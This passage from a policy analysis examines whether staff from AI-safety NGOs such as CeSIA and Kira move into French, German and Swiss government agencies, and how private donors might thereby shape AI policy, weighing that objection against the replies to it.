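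The other two, Chabanol and Chrétien, came from consulting and a think tank. None of the nine mentions an AI risk NGO. This is weak evidence about AI staff, because these are senior managers, most of whom started their careers long before CeSIA existed. An engineer who moved from CeSIA to ANSSI in 2025 would not appear among them.

Chrétien's career shows how work outside government can prepare someone for a post inside it. While she ran the think tank, she sat on an observatory of online hate at the media regulator Arcom and in a group on digital education at the data protection authority CNIL. Regulators could therefore get to know her work before ANSSI hired her. CeSIA's round tables also gave its staff a chance to meet officials, but only briefly. Chrétien had also worked in public affairs and crisis management for almost seven years, which may have mattered more for her job as cabinet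 director.

Less evidence is available for Germany and Switzerland. Zimmer, who built the BSI's AI unit, joined the agency years before Kira entered the lobby register. No staff list is available for the DE-AISI. In Switzerland, the only member of the Geneva summit team named in the press, Fabiola Gianotti, came from CERN. This count does not cover the backgrounds of AI staff at Inria, LNE, PEReN and the Swiss federal offices, which a proper comparison would also need.

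### Donors' priorities

Even a few placements could matter politically, because private donors pay for much of the NGOs' work. Donors choose which organisations can grow, and these organisations tend to hire people who share their concerns. Staff who then join a ministry bring their view of which AI risks deserve attention. A critic could object that this would let donors influence public policy without winning a vote or appearing in a lobby register.

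The NGOs are open about wanting to change policy. CeSIA's founders told donors they hoped to "nudge France towards more safety". In its May 2026 recruitment post, CeSIA said it wanted to build the capacity to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. A former CeSIA analyst in the economy ministry might try to give neutral advice and still treat binding rules as the obvious answer.

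In Germany, a former Kira analyst might help decide what the DE-AISI should study. If the analyst had spent three years arguing for Kira's narrow mandate, they might give less attention to the DFKI researchers' broader proposal. This could happen without any donor asking for it, since the analyst could have held the same view before joining Kira.

This influence is easier to examine at Kira than at CeSIA. Kira's register entry lists three large donors for 2025 with approximate sums: the GTR Foundation, the private donor Reinhard Wiesemann with 30,001–40,000 euros, and the Mercator foundation with 10,001–20,000 euros. Kira reported no public grant above 10,000 euros. CeSIA's launch announcement names most of its main funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but gives no amounts and describes one only as a new Swedish foundation. There is also some public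 money, as the EU's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the ML4Good camps.

Supporters of such moves can reply that governments lack this expertise and choose whom they hire. Candidates from an NGO compete with people from universities and companies, and those who get the job must follow the minister's decisions. A ministry that avoided NGO staff would still be exposed to outside interests, since many of the other people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them and may have a financial stake in lighter rules.

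Jade Leung was head of research and partnerships at GovAI for almost three years and joined OpenAI in 2021. She later worked for the British government, as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and, from August 2025, as the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025).

Leung's career supports the reply, since the government could judge her on her work at OpenAI and the institute as well as at GovAI. But it also shows why the objection matters, because one specialist can end up advising a head of government directly.

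The government's freedom to choose does not fully answer the objection. A ministry that hires an expert because nobody there understands the subject will find it hard to tell when that expert's priorities are shaping the advice. A single specialist would be hard to contradict without others from different backgrounds to check the work.

Who pays former NGO staff also affects their independence. An official on a ministry salary no longer depends on the NGO's donors, though they may hope to return to the NGO. A researcher on a foundation-funded secondment still depends on the foundation for the next contract. A government that accepted such secondments would have good reason to publish the funder's name and keep the researcher away from decisions that affect the funder or the NGO.
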